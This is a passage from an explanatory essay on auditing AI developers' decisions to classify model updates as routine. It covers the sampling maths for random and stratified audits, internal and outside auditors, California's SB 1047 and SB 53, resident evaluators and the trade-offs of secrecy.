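A better appeal body would make little difference. Even if every justified objection succeeded, appeals would correct only three misses. If the company sent all staff a weekly list of the changes it had classed as routine, and this doubled the share of misses that someone noticed, appeals would correct nearly five. The list would take almost no effort to send, though people may stop reading it if it contains 200 changes a week.

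An audit can find mistakes that nobody has noticed. The expert passed 9,526 changes as routine, so a random audit of 5% would examine 476. On average it would find one of the 20 misses, assuming that the auditors recognise every miss they see. The chance that it would find none is

0.95^20 = 36%

A small random audit therefore corrects fewer mistakes than the appeals do, but it provides an estimate of the error rate. One miss in 476 audited changes suggests about 20 in the 9,526 that the expert passed. This estimate is rough, because the result is compatible with a total of anywhere from one to about 110 misses, but repeated audits would narrow the range. The number of successful appeals doesn't provide such an estimate, because two in a year could mean that the company made few mistakes or that its staff were afraid to object.

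Auditors can find more by concentrating on changes that are likely to have the wrong class. Suppose half of the misses are among the 953 routine changes that touched a system prompt or safety filter, and the other half are among the remaining 8,573. If the auditors split their 476 checks equally between the two groups, the expected number of misses is

10 × 238/953 + 10 × 238/8,573 = 2.8

That is nearly three times as many as before. The auditors can still estimate the overall error rate if they choose files at random within each group, but not if they pick them by instinct.

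At two hours a check, the audit would take 952 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. It would not delay any release, because the changes have already gone out. But a dangerous change may be in use for months before an auditor reads the file. Auditors who share the expert's blind spots may also approve the same mistakes and report an error rate of zero.

### Standing checks on AI developers

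An AI developer could set up such audits itself. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit team that reports to the board of directors and is independent of senior management. The team would check whether the company's risk management works. It could choose which files to examine and also handle complaints from staff. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on its auditors.

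The audit team's most useful task for updates would be to sample those that never reached a safety committee. At OpenAI, for example, it could look for updates that product teams never referred to the Safety Advisory Group. The developer would first have to record its decisions not to refer updates.

Outside auditors are harder for management to control, although the company usually pays them. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023, and 98% agreed that leading developers should commission outside audits of their models. But an audit of a model may not cover the decisions about which updates to test, so the auditors' instructions need to include those too.

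Lawmakers have been more divided. California's SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, arguing that it would harm innovation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The following year California passed SB 53, but legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft before the final vote. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

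Another proposal is to place evaluators inside AI companies permanently. The NRC already does something similar at nuclear plants, where its resident inspectors check modifications every year, according to its Office of the Inspector General. A resident evaluator at an AI company could read an update's file on the day of its release, and might also hear about a meeting like the one where Boeing employees agreed how to describe MCAS.

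On-site evaluators would also need a manageable amount to read. An international review found that the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf, or more than 60 per engineer. Evaluators who depend on a company for access and explanations may also come to share its view of what is routine. Moving them between companies every few years would help, though they would lose some of what they had learned.

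Opponents of outside checks object to the cost, the delay and the risk of exposing secrets. Cost is a serious problem for small developers, but a company that makes 10,000 changes a year can afford to hire an auditor for six months. Delay is a good objection to requiring outside approval before every update, but a much weaker one to auditing updates after release.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. An evaluator may need to see unreleased models, training methods and security arrangements, and each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. In one compromise, Anthropic let METR read material that it kept out of the published assessment, but readers had to trust that the missing details would not have changed their minds. An audit of classifications could reveal much less and still be useful. The auditor could publish how many routine updates it sampled, how it chose them and how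 many were misclassified, without describing any of the models.
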